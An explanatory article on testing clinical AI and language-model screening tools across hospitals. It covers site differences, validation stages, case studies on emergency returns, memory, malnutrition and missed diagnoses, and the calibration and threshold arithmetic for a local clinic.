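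Most of the evidence on how tools perform at new sites comes from conventional prediction models, which learn their weights from particular hospitals' records. General-purpose language models do not, so a change of site should affect them less. It can still affect them, because developers usually write the prompt, choose the worked examples and set the threshold using one hospital's patients, and the model can use only what local staff record.

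### What differs between hospitals

Hospitals differ in what their clinicians write down, when, and in how much detail. Doctors tend to order a test because they suspect something, so the presence of a result carries information. Lasko and colleagues warn that a powerful model can learn what it means at one hospital that a test was done on a weekend or ordered by a particular doctor, and these patterns may not hold elsewhere. The same problem affects notes. Suppose the nurses at one clinic write a line about memory at every yearly visit, while those at another write nothing unless the family raises a concern. A memory screen that reads notes will miss more cases at the second clinic, even if the patients are identical.

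Hospitals also differ in which facts they keep in coded fields, such as drop-down lists and billing codes, and which they leave in free text. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used emergency visits from two American academic hospitals, Weill Cornell in New York and Vanderbilt in Nashville. The ethnicity field was "unknown" for 0.2% of the Weill Cornell sample and 61% of the Vanderbilt sample.

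Hospitals may use different codes for the same field. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* describes six sites that each used a different set of codes for the same injectable antibiotic, vancomycin. Only the coding style of the hospital that trained the model seemed to give a signal strong enough for the model to recognise. This is less of a problem for a language model that reads the word "vancomycin", and Liu and colleagues translated all their codes into plain names before giving them to the models.

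Patients at a new site also differ in how easy their condition is to detect, as well as in how many have it. A memory clinic, for example, sees more advanced dementia than a family doctor does, and advanced dementia is easier to spot. Accuracy can therefore rise at a new site as well as fall. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, models trained at one hospital generally did worse at the others, but readmission was easier to predict for one of the hospitals, even with models trained elsewhere. Correcting for differences in patients' recorded characteristics barely helped.

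Finally, the reference standard may not mean the same thing everywhere. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* describes a model that predicts hospital stays of more than four days. The length of a stay depends on the patient's recovery, but also on the hospital's discharge rules, its bed management and the patient's support at home. Epic, a medical-records software company, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model was less accurate when outside researchers tested it, and Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the researchers' more careful definition of sepsis.

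### Five tests, from the developer's data to live use

The easiest test uses held-out patients, whom the developers set aside at the start for the final score. It exposes overfitting, in which a model relies on patterns that appeared only by chance in the data used to build it. The test works only if the held-out patients play no part in building the tool. Researchers on a well-known chest X-ray project at first split their data by image instead of by patient, so images of one person could end up in both the building and test sets. With a language model, the equivalent mistake is to read the errors on the test patients and then rewrite the prompt. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, found a similar mistake in a study of a model that reads brain scans. Its developers had picked the best version by its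 score on the test set.

In a harder test, the developers build the tool on older records and score it on newer ones. This shows whether the tool still works after changes in staff, treatment and coding, but both sets of records still reflect the same hospital's practices.

External validation tests an unchanged tool on patients from a place that was not involved in building it. Two of the models that Adiniaev and colleagues reviewed were tested this way, and both read images. The first classified people as normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease with 94% accuracy on its developers' data, and with 86% and 89% accuracy on two outside collections. The second also predicted scores on a standard memory test. Its predictions explained 90% of the variation between people in the developers' data but only 25% in the outside data, which is too little to be of much use there.

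A single accuracy figure can hide poor decisions. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* tested models that predict death by moving them between two intensive-care databases with the threshold fixed. In one direction, logistic regression correctly predicted 18 of 33 deaths but also predicted death for 33 of 77 survivors. In the other, it correctly predicted 44 of 117 deaths and wrongly predicted death for 422 survivors. The move doesn't explain every error, since one of the other models already missed deaths at its original threshold before the move.

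All of these tests can use stored records, which are tidier than live ones. In a silent run, the tool works on patients as they come in, and staff record its output without acting on it or, ideally, seeing it. They later compare the output with what the clinicians found. A silent run can reveal that the note the tool depends on is often still unsigned when the tool runs, or that the live data feed leaves out a field. Stanford's surgical tool lost specificity in live use, which a test on old charts could not have shown. Because nobody acts on the flags in a silent run, the flags also cannot influence the diagnoses later used as the reference standard.

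The last test is to repeat the local check at intervals, because the hospital's patients, note templates and model versions keep changing.

Few studies get far along this sequence. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* reviewed 32 studies of all kinds of AI, not only language models. Of these, 27 used internal validation, nine tested on later patients, fewer than nine tested on other hospitals or regions, and one tested in real time. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* reports external validation in nine of 21 studies that combine language models with hand-written rules or other structured knowledge.

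Many evaluations of language models involve no patients. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites a review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, of which 5% used real patient data and 1.2% looked at calibration. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 21 of 31 studies used invented or hand-picked cases, which usually lack the gaps and contradictions of a real chart. Most of the 31 also asked the model each question only once. None of the 11 Alzheimer's studies in Adiniaev and colleagues' review tested a model prospectively, on patients as they came in for care.

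No agreed standard requires developers to do more. *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI*, an MLO article, summarises a *Nature Medicine* editorial on the lack of clear agreement about how much evidence makes a claim about medical AI credible. The editorial calls for guidelines that consider the effect on patients as well as statistical scores. In the emergency-department review, 20 of the 32 studies gave no information on whether others could access the data or code. For a screening tool, a reader needs at least the number of true cases in each sample, how the reference standard was established, the exact model version, and which patients the prompt's authors had already seen.

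### Emergency return visits at two hospitals

Liu and colleagues tested the same approach at both of their hospitals and compared it with simpler methods at each. They wanted to predict which patients sent home from the emergency department would return within nine days and need admission. They drew random samples of 100,000 visits at Weill Cornell and 10,000 at Vanderbilt, all between January 2022 and August 2025. Returns that led to admission were rare, with 1,247 in the Weill Cornell sample (1.25%) and 106 in the Vanderbilt sample (1.06%).

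The language model first read the emergency notes and the coded data and wrote a summary of how ill the patient was. It then used the summary and the coded data to answer yes or no to whether the patient would return and be admitted. The team turned the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens into a risk score. In some versions, the prompt also included up to three similar past patients who had returned and three who had not. Each hospital allowed a different commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at Weill Cornell and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at Vanderbilt. Both also ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

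The conventional models used for comparison were trained on each hospital's own data. They included logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors, and CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

| Method | AUC at Weill Cornell | AUC at Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, coded data | 0.691 | 0.799 |
| CatBoost, coded data | 0.723 | 0.720 |
| CatBoost, coded data and notes | 0.666 | 0.765 |
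| Commercial model, no examples | 0.703 | 0.789 |
| Commercial model, three examples of each outcome | 0.746 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | 0.683 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-8B, three examples of each outcome | 0.713 | 0.667 |

At Weill Cornell, the best language-model setup scored 0.746 and the best conventional model scored 0.723. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the language-model setup was the best of four that the team tried with Gemini. On a shared test set with 231 returns, Gemini caught 30 that CatBoost missed and missed 38 that CatBoost caught.

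The language model's advantage disappeared at Vanderbilt, where logistic regression on coded data scored 0.799 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.789, a difference that was not significant. Logistic regression takes minutes to train on an ordinary processor, so Vanderbilt would pay for the language model's computing without getting better results.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises from differences in the coded data. At Vanderbilt, the coded data may already capture most of what predicts a return, so a model that also reads the notes has little to add. At Weill Cornell, the coded data may capture less, so the notes matter more. They acknowledge that the study is consistent with this explanation but does not demonstrate it.

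The study's results give some reasons to doubt the explanation that Vanderbilt has richer coded data. CatBoost did about equally well on coded data at the two hospitals (0.723 and 0.720), and a third conventional method, a neural network, did worse at Vanderbilt, so only the logistic regression results support the explanation. Adding the notes to CatBoost helped at Vanderbilt and hurt at Weill Cornell, the opposite of what the explanation predicts, although the team's crude way of feeding in the notes may have caused this.

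Chance could well explain the difference instead. The conventional models trained on 80% of the data. If the remaining 20% was the test set at Vanderbilt, as was roughly the case at Weill Cornell, the comparison at Vanderbilt involved only about 21 returns. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.18 in favour of logistic regression to 0.07 in favour of GPT-5 mini. The two commercial models may also differ in skill. Qwen3-8B, the only language model that ran at both hospitals, did not beat the best conventional model at either.

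The setup did not transfer well either. Worked examples raised Gemini's AUC at Weill Cornell from 0.703 to 0.746, but they lowered GPT-5 mini's at Vanderbilt from 0.789 to 0.758 and Qwen's from 0.730 to 0.667. A hospital that copied the best setup from Weill Cornell could have had a worse tool than it would have had without the examples.

The team also checked the summaries for invented facts, but only at Weill Cornell. Software compared each condition, drug, measurement and procedure in a summary with the patient's data and counted those it could not match, after allowing for common inferences such as anaemia from a low haemoglobin. About 24% of Gemini's summaries and 22% of Qwen's contained at least one unsupported fact. Most of these facts were conditions. The check could not detect a wrong judgement of severity or an invented story about the patient's symptoms, so Liu and colleagues regard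 it as a conservative signal. Roughly one in four summaries may mislead a clinician who reads them to decide whether to trust the flag.

Both hospitals counted only returns to their own emergency departments. A patient who later went to a different hospital and was admitted there was therefore counted as a correct discharge, which probably happens more often in a city with many hospitals. Liu and colleagues advise other hospitals to try a simple model on local coded data before paying for a language model, and this advice holds whichever explanation is right.

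### A memory screen on balanced and realistic samples

Mass General Brigham's screen for cognitive concerns was tested only within one hospital group, yet its sensitivity fell from 91% on a balanced sample to 62% on a more realistic one, where a third of the patients had cognitive concerns. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), written by the group that developed the tool, attributes the drop to "prevalence shift", which it says affects every medical AI system between development and use.

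If a tool's sensitivity is lower in a second sample than in the first, a difference in prevalence alone cannot explain the drop, because sensitivity is calculated only from true cases. Unless the drop is due to chance, either the cases differed between the samples or the tool had an unfair advantage on the first.

The prompt probably had an unfair advantage on the balanced sample. The system consists of five "agents", copies of a language model with different jobs. One classifies the patients, others study its missed cases and false alarms, and the rest combine their suggestions into a better prompt. The loop repeats until the results meet a target or stop improving. This is an efficient way to write a prompt, and CLAI reports that the result outperformed the prompt that human experts refined. But a prompt rewritten until it does well on certain patients may not do as well on others. If the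 agents learned from the balanced sample, as CLAI's account suggests, the 91% measures how well the prompt fits the patients it was tuned on, and the 62% is the better estimate of how it would perform on new ones.

The patients may also differ. Researchers who assemble a balanced sample often pick clear cases and clear non-cases. A realistic sample also includes people whose only trace of memory trouble is an entry in a problem list, and the tool handles these cases poorly.

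The small samples probably explain some of the drop in sensitivity, but not all of it. If each sample had about 100 of the study's 200 patients, the realistic sample had 33 cases, and its measured sensitivity of 62% would be compatible with a true value from 45% to 76%. The other sample would have had 50 cases, and the range for its measured 91% would be 80% to 96%, which does not overlap with the first.

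In CLAI, an expert who reviewed the disagreements found the tool's reasoning appropriate in 44% of its apparent misses. If none of those patients had a cognitive problem, the tool's sensitivity would be about 74% instead of 62%. That assumption is generous, because a tool can reason sensibly from sparse notes and still miss a patient with memory loss.

CLAI also writes that clinicians can trust the tool when it flags a concern, because its specificity is 98%. That is fair in a group where a third of the patients are cases, since about 94% of the flags would be correct. At a prevalence of 3%, 300 of 10,000 patients would have a memory problem. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool would find 186 of them and miss 114, more than a third. It would also wrongly flag 194 of the 9,700 others, so the PPV would be 186 / 380, or about 49%.

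### A malnutrition screen with one hospital behind it

Hospitals have to screen new patients for malnutrition, usually through a nurse who asks about weight loss and appetite. HealthLeap, a San Francisco company, sells software that screens patients from their charts. *Houston Methodist Partners with HealthLeap to Launch AI-Driven Clinical Screening Platform* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software will check every adult inpatient in the Houston Methodist system every day. The study behind the tool comes from a different hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, and most of its authors work for HealthLeap.

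In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Hospital Malnutrition Screening*, Bernstein, Janeke and colleagues (2025) used the records of 106,449 patients admitted between 2019 and 2022. The language model only reads the longest early note for each patient and answers 20 multiple-choice questions about it. A conventional model then combines the answers with weight, laboratory results, diagnoses and other chart data into a risk score from 0 to 100. The combined system performed well when tested on the 14,094 patients with the latest discharge dates, with an AUC of 0.92 on the first day in hospital.

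The researchers set the threshold so that the software flagged 950 patients, the same number the nurses had flagged using their questions. The software flagged 49% of the patients whose discharge codes listed malnutrition, and the nurses flagged 24%. This is an improvement, although the software still missed about half of these patients.

The tool's measured performance depends on the reference standard. Discharge codes identified 1,071 cases in the test group, and the dietitians' records identified 670. According to the codes, 55% of the tool's first-day flags were correct, but only 37% of those same flags were correct according to the dietitians' records.

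Neither the list of coded patients nor the dietitians' list is complete. Bernstein and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 50% of hospital patients are malnourished, but only 7.6% of these patients had the code. Some patients saw a dietitian only because a doctor or a nurse's screening had led to a referral, so the dietitians' list partly reflects who was referred. A hospital with more dietitians or more thorough coders would produce a different list, and the same software would get a different score.

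The paper lists the single hospital as a limitation but argues that the results probably carry over because Cedars-Sinai treats a wide range of patients and other hospitals record the same kinds of data. The variety of patients does help, but the same field can mean different things at different hospitals, as the vancomycin codes did, and this model uses billing codes and meal records, which depend on local habits. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, a review, describes what appears to be the same study, so it probably doesn't add evidence from a second hospital. Houston Methodist plans to track length of stay and the accuracy of its documentation. To learn how many malnourished patients the software misses, it would also have to send dietitians to a sample of patients the software did not flag.

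### Whether local checks should replace outside tests

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that external validation answers the wrong question, so they would not ask HealthLeap for a study at a second hospital. Companies sell one model to very different hospitals, and researchers tend to choose outside datasets because they are available, so success on one or two of them is weak evidence of how the model will perform for the next buyer. Some models also use information about how a hospital works and should not be expected to do equally well everywhere. They write that if a model that predicts readmissions were just as accurate in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

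One proposed alternative to relying on outside studies is recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the tool on its own past records, runs it silently, adjusts it with data from the silent run, and repeats the test at intervals after launch. Proponents note that software companies routinely monitor their own models this way, and that Epic moved in this direction when it announced that it would tune its sepsis model to each hospital after criticism of the model's local performance. The case for local validation is stronger for language models in one respect, because the vendor may have replaced the tested version by the time an outside study appears.

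Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, start from the same facts. Patients and measurements differ and change over time, so a model's performance will vary between places. Youssef and colleagues cite the paper in support of their doubts, but the paper calls for more and better validation studies that measure how much performance varies, along with monitoring and updating.

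The two positions differ on how much a hospital can learn from tests elsewhere before it buys a tool. It learns little from one outside test but can learn a good deal from ten, because a tool whose AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 in ten hospitals is a safer choice than one whose AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.90, even if their averages match. Local testing cannot show how much performance varies between hospitals, and it begins only after the hospital has spent money and staff time connecting the tool to its records.

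Local checks also need more patients than many clinics have. At a prevalence of 3%, experts would have to review about 3,300 charts to find 100 true cases, and a sensitivity of 62% measured on 100 cases still has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way. Small amounts of local data may help adapt a model, as Youssef and colleagues say, but showing that it works takes more. Vanderbilt, a large academic hospital, sampled 10,000 visits and could not tell whether its language model was better or worse than logistic regression. A clinic that adjusts the tool on its silent-run data also needs new patients for the final test, or it repeats the mistake of testing a prompt on the cases used to develop it.

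Repeating the check after launch is also difficult because staff who act on the flags examine flagged patients more closely than the rest. The clinic's records therefore come to include many cases the tool found and few that it missed, and the tool's sensitivity will seem to improve even though the tool hasn't changed. Having clinicians assess a random sample of unflagged patients at each check corrects for this. The sample has to be large, because at 3% prevalence and with the memory screen's accuracy, only about 12 in every 1,000 unflagged patients would be missed cases.

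The case for replacing outside tests with local ones is strongest for big hospital systems with many patients and their own data staff. A small clinic can still run the tool for a few weeks without showing clinicians the results, to catch gross failures such as a broken data feed or ten times the expected number of flags. But it has to rely on tests at several similar clinics to estimate how many cases the tool will miss.

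## Setting the threshold for one clinic

A small clinic may have to rely on other clinics' data to estimate how many cases the tool will miss, but it needs its own threshold. The right threshold depends on how common the condition is among its patients and how many flags its staff can follow up. It also depends on how the software turns the language model's text into a score.

### Four ways to get a score

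The simplest tools prompt the model for a yes or a no and produce no score, so the clinic can change the number of flags only by rewording the prompt. Staff who receive 1,160 flags also cannot tell which to open first.

A prompt can instead ask for a probability from 0 to 100, known as stated confidence. This works with any model, but a reply of "70" is generated text like any other and may not be based on a calculation of risk.

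Software can also read the probability that the model assigns to its answer token. If the model must answer "1" for yes or "0" for no, and the two tokens have scores z₁ and z₀, the tool's score is

p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀))

This gives a finely graded number from a single run, although some providers do not release token probabilities.

Finally, a clinic can run the model several times and use the share of runs that return yes as the score. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one and allow only eleven different scores. At a temperature of 0 on a stable server, every score would be 0 or 1 because all the runs would return the same answer.

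### How well the scores match real risk

Researchers often measure poor calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into groups by probability, find the gap in each group between the average probability and the actual rate, and average the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |actual rateₘ − average probabilityₘ|

An ECE of 0.10 means the probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better for both.

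Much of the evidence comes from exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical questions each and prompted them to rate their certainty. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. Average calibration error varied about threefold between specialties, from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

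*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token probabilities did somewhat better than stated confidence, although the gap for GPT-4o was small (Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.10). Other studies have found the opposite. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which method does better can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same.

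A model that accurately estimates the chance that an exam answer is right can still be wrong about the chance that a patient is ill. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a small model that returns token probabilities without writing text. Its expected calibration error was between 0.028 and 0.063 on three sets of exam questions and case descriptions. On hospital patients, its average predicted risk of death was 31.2%, but only 2.6% died. It still ranked the patients well (AUC 0.926), though it may have helped that the team had adapted the model on notes from the same hospital database.

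Other models ranked patients no better than chance. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two older open-weight models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked about sepsis, irregular heartbeat and heart failure. The average AUC was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.51 for stated confidence. The token probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337. The calibration of stated confidence was also unstable, and adding the patient's sex to the input changed the ECE of Llama 3 70B on heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01.

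Asking a model to reason before it answers can make its token probability useless as a score. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B predict which of 3,228 hospital patients would die. When it answered directly, its confidence in the chosen answer ranged from 50% to nearly 100%. When it wrote its reasons first, its confidence never fell below 99.98%. In 72% of cases the reasoning ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", so the answer token only repeated what the model had already written. The scores were then all practically 0 or 1, so no threshold could separate the patients within either group.

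Jang and colleagues also scored patients by the share of ten runs that predicted death. The ECE was 0.236 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.583 for Qwen3-14B. About 13% of patients in that database died, so an error that large means Qwen predicted death far too often. Telling the models to weigh the evidence on both sides lowered the errors only slightly, to 0.205 and 0.575. The team then trained a model to write a separate case for each outcome, with no verdict before the answer token. This reduced the ECE by 83% compared with the best earlier language-model method, but the training requires thousands of labelled patients.

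### A kidney screen built on token probabilities

*LLM4CKD* (Kabir and Munira, 2026) used token probabilities to screen for early chronic kidney disease, which usually has no symptoms. Its main data came from 284 adults in rural Bangladesh, 112 of whom had the disease. The prompt listed facts such as age, diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia, left out the direct kidney measurements, and told the model to answer with a single token, 0 or 1.

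Without worked examples, the best two of the five models did about as well as existing kidney risk scores. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.78 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.79 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for five existing tools. Both models had better Brier scores than all five tools, though refitting the tools to local patients might close much of that gap. The prompt format mattered a great deal. Cutting the list of facts to the most useful ones raised Llama 3's balanced accuracy from 0.51 to 0.74 in one format and lowered Mistral's from 0.67 to 0.50 in another. Those facts were chosen in an earlier analysis of the same 284 people, which gave the shorter list an advantage.

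Adding worked examples to the prompt changed how many people the model flagged far more than how well it ranked them. With four examples, Qwen had an AUC of 0.87 and a sensitivity of 87%. With eight, the AUC was 0.88 but the sensitivity was 51%, because the model's probabilities for many more true cases fell below the cut-off. Each test used only about 57 people and the results varied widely over the five repeats, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A clinic that adds examples to a working prompt should still expect to set its threshold again.

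### Missed diagnoses in emergency departments

The same gap between ranking and flagging appears when different models read the same charts. Hospitals look for missed diagnoses by reviewing the charts of patients whose records show a warning sign, called a trigger. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) used two triggers at nine hospitals in the Beth Israel Lahey Health group in Massachusetts. One picked out patients who went home from the emergency department and were admitted within 72 hours. The other picked out patients who moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours of admission.

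Two emergency physicians from a group of five read each chart. The physicians found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 21 of 191 returning patients (11.0%) and 18 of 97 intensive-care transfers (18.6%). Six models then received the same prompt and records. Each gave a yes-or-no answer, a probability from 0% to 100%, and a reason. The team calculated sensitivity and specificity from the yes-or-no answers and the AUC from the probabilities.

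| Model | Returns: AUC | Returns: sensitivity / specificity | Transfers: AUC | Transfers: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 86% / 56% | 0.61 | 56% / 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.68 | 71% / 58% | 0.65 | 22% / 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | 48% / 79% | 0.68 | 22% / 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.70 | 62% / 69% | 0.69 | 22% / 94% |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 57% / 67% | 0.82 | 33% / 94% |
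| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 43% / 83% | 0.57 | 6% / 98% |

Among the returning patients, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the charts about equally well. Sonnet found 15 of the 21 missed diagnoses and raised 72 false alarms, while Opus found 10 and raised 35. The difference is mostly in how readily each model flags a chart, which a clinic could adjust by setting a threshold on the probabilities.

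With the same prompt, every model was also less likely to answer yes to missed diagnoses among the transfers. GPT-5 had by far the best AUC in that group, but its yes-or-no answers caught only six of 18 cases. With a lower threshold on its probabilities, it could catch at least 15 and still clear 43 of the 97 charts.

A model's agreement with doctors was a poor guide to how well it found cases. GPT-5 mini rarely gave a positive answer and agreed with the individual physicians almost as closely as they agreed with one another, but it found only 10 of the 39 missed diagnoses.

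Physicians took a median of five minutes per chart, so one physician would need 24 hours to read all 288. For each group of patients, the team looked for the strictest threshold that kept sensitivity at 80% or more. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the returns, clearing 99, and GPT-5 did best on the transfers, clearing 43. Reading the remaining 146 charts would take 12.2 hours.

That saving is probably optimistic, because the team chose the thresholds on the same 39 cases it used to measure the saving. The hospital would also have to run a different model for each group, and up to seven of the 39 missed diagnoses would go unread. Marks and colleagues recommend using the models to sort charts before a clinician reviews them, not for standalone use.

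### Refitting the scores with local cases

A clinic can correct badly calibrated scores without changing the model. It runs the tool on patients whose charts its own clinicians have labelled, sorts them into groups by score, and plots each group's average score against the share who have the condition. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. If the points fall elsewhere, the clinic can fit a correction called logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling:

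ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the tool's score, p′ is the corrected risk, and ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds. The intercept a moves all the risks up or down, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. Ordinary logistic regression on the labelled patients estimates both. A well-calibrated tool has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log odds, so the software must first move them slightly inwards.

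*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a tool for appendicitis in children that combines a language model with a conventional one. In Regensburg, its AUC was 0.98, its calibration intercept was close to 0 and its calibration slope was 0.51. That slope means its high predictions were too high and its low predictions too low, so a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% to about 25%.

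Recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. It cannot fix scores that rank patients at random, as those in the study by Gao and colleagues did, but it can help a great deal when the ranking is good. Lee and colleagues cut their model's ECE for hospital deaths from 0.286 to 0.007, or to about 0.03 when they used only 50 labelled admissions.

The result with 50 admissions is less impressive than it looks. At a death rate of 2.6%, a random 50 would include about one death, and an average error of three percentage points is larger than the death rate. A tool that gave every patient an estimated risk of 2.6% would have almost no calibration error but would be useless for screening. For a rare condition, the clinic should check the patients near the threshold, where a wrong estimate changes what happens to them.

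Refitting on very few patients can also make decisions worse. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, predicted three clinical outcomes with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, using 10 to 50 labelled patients. The raw token probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Platt scaling compressed them into a narrow band, and on two of the three outcomes the new scores led to worse decisions than the raw ones. Beta calibration, which can adjust the high and low ends of the scale by different amounts, gave the best results overall.

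### Correcting for a different prevalence

A tool that is well calibrated at one clinic may overstate the risk at another simply because the condition is rarer there. The correction uses the same odds arithmetic as for a flag, with a likelihood ratio for each score:

odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

Suppose developers tuned a tool at a clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, and a patient there gets a score of 0.50. Her odds were 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 before the score and are 0.50 / 0.50 = 1 after it, so the likelihood ratio is 4. At a clinic with 2% prevalence, a patient with the same score starts with odds of 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying by 4 gives 0.0816, which is a risk of about 7.5%. In general, with π₁ as the old prevalence and π₂ as the new one,

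new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

This is the same as logistic recalibration with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.5. If the second clinic kept the threshold of 0.50, it would flag patients with a risk as low as 7.5%. To flag only patients who are more likely than not to have the condition, it would need a threshold of 0.92.

The correction assumes that a given score is equally informative at both clinics. That may not be true, so the correction is best used as a starting point until local labels are available.

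Developers sometimes create the same mismatch by giving rare cases extra weight during training. *Structured MOAKS-based MRI features for predicting medial joint space narrowing progression* describes a conventional model of knee arthritis whose average predicted risk was 43%, although only 9.3% of the patients got worse. Recalibration on separate patients lowered the average prediction to about 11%.

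### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

With scores that match real risks, the threshold follows from how bad each kind of mistake is. Let M be the harm of missing a case and F the harm of a false alarm. Flagging a patient with risk p is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Bigan and Dufour judged their tools at thresholds of 5% to 30% for death from sepsis, in effect treating a missed death as about two to 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

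The formula can also test a proposed threshold. In the clinic of 10,000 patients, lowering the threshold caused 98 more false alarms for each extra case found. That is worth doing only if missing a case is at least 98 times as bad as a false alarm, which might be true of a treatable cancer but is unlikely for mild anxiety.

Many studies choose the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a rule named after the statistician William Youden, without deciding how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The rule implicitly treats a missed case as (1 − prevalence) / prevalence times as bad as a false alarm, which is 49 times at 2% prevalence and four times at 20%. For a well-calibrated tool, it sets the threshold at a predicted probability equal to the prevalence.

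Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, show how much the choice of threshold matters. They predicted which students at a Chinese university would score above the cut-off on a depression questionnaire, using their results on other questionnaires. They set thresholds by Youden's rule on first-year students, 16% of whom were above the cut-off, and tested the thresholds on 2,186 second-years. For XGBoost, a conventional model, the rule gave a threshold of 0.174, close to the 16% prevalence, as expected in theory.

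| XGBoost, per 1,000 second-year students | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.174 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity / specificity | 32% / 98% | 87% / 62% |
| Cases missed | 167 | 32 |
| False alarms | 16 | 286 |

By these counts, the lower threshold does less harm if a missed case is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. The threshold also affected how the language models compared. A GPT model and a Gemini model were practically tied on a combined measure of accuracy at a threshold of 0.50, but Gemini was clearly ahead with the thresholds from the first-year students. Over ten runs on 2,258 third-year students, the GPT model's answer changed at least once for 23.6% of students, compared with 1.5% for Gemini, and a precise threshold is of limited use when so many scores cross it between runs.

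Limited staff time can require a stricter threshold than the harms alone would. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* defined two thresholds in advance for a conventional model that predicts which patients' HIV treatment is not working. The "screening-first" threshold catches at least 95% of these patients in the training data, and the "capacity-first" threshold flags only the 5% of patients with the highest scores.

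In the clinic of 10,000 patients, a capacity-first threshold that flags 5% of patients would produce 500 flags a year instead of 1,160. If the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, those 500 flags would include about 155 of the 200 cases, compared with 180 among the 1,160. Managers can then decide whether finding 25 more cases a year justifies the staff needed to follow up another 660 flags. A clinic can also grade its flags, as Stanford does by labeling its surgical tool's flags strong or weak.

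### How many charts a clinic has to label

To estimate a sensitivity Se to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a clinic needs about

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

true cases. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 cases. At 2% prevalence, the clinic would have to label some 6,900 randomly chosen charts to find them. At five minutes a chart, the pace of the physicians in the missed-diagnosis study, that is nearly 580 hours of reading, before anyone pays for a second reader. At 20% prevalence, about 700 charts would be enough.

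With fewer cases, the estimates become very imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4's sensitivity of 86% among returning patients is based on 21 cases, and its confidence interval runs from 65% to 95%. Marks and colleagues could not show that the model ranked the charts better than any of the other models.

Enriched sampling reduces the labeling work by drawing more charts from the groups likely to contain cases. The clinic could label all 1,160 flagged charts and a random 1,000 of the 8,840 unflagged ones. It would find the 180 flagged cases and about two missed ones. Each chart in the unflagged sample stands for 8.84 patients, so the two misses represent about 18, and the estimated sensitivity is 180 / 198, or 91%. This takes 2,160 charts instead of 6,900, but the estimate depends heavily on the two misses. Because of sampling error, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 74% to 99%.

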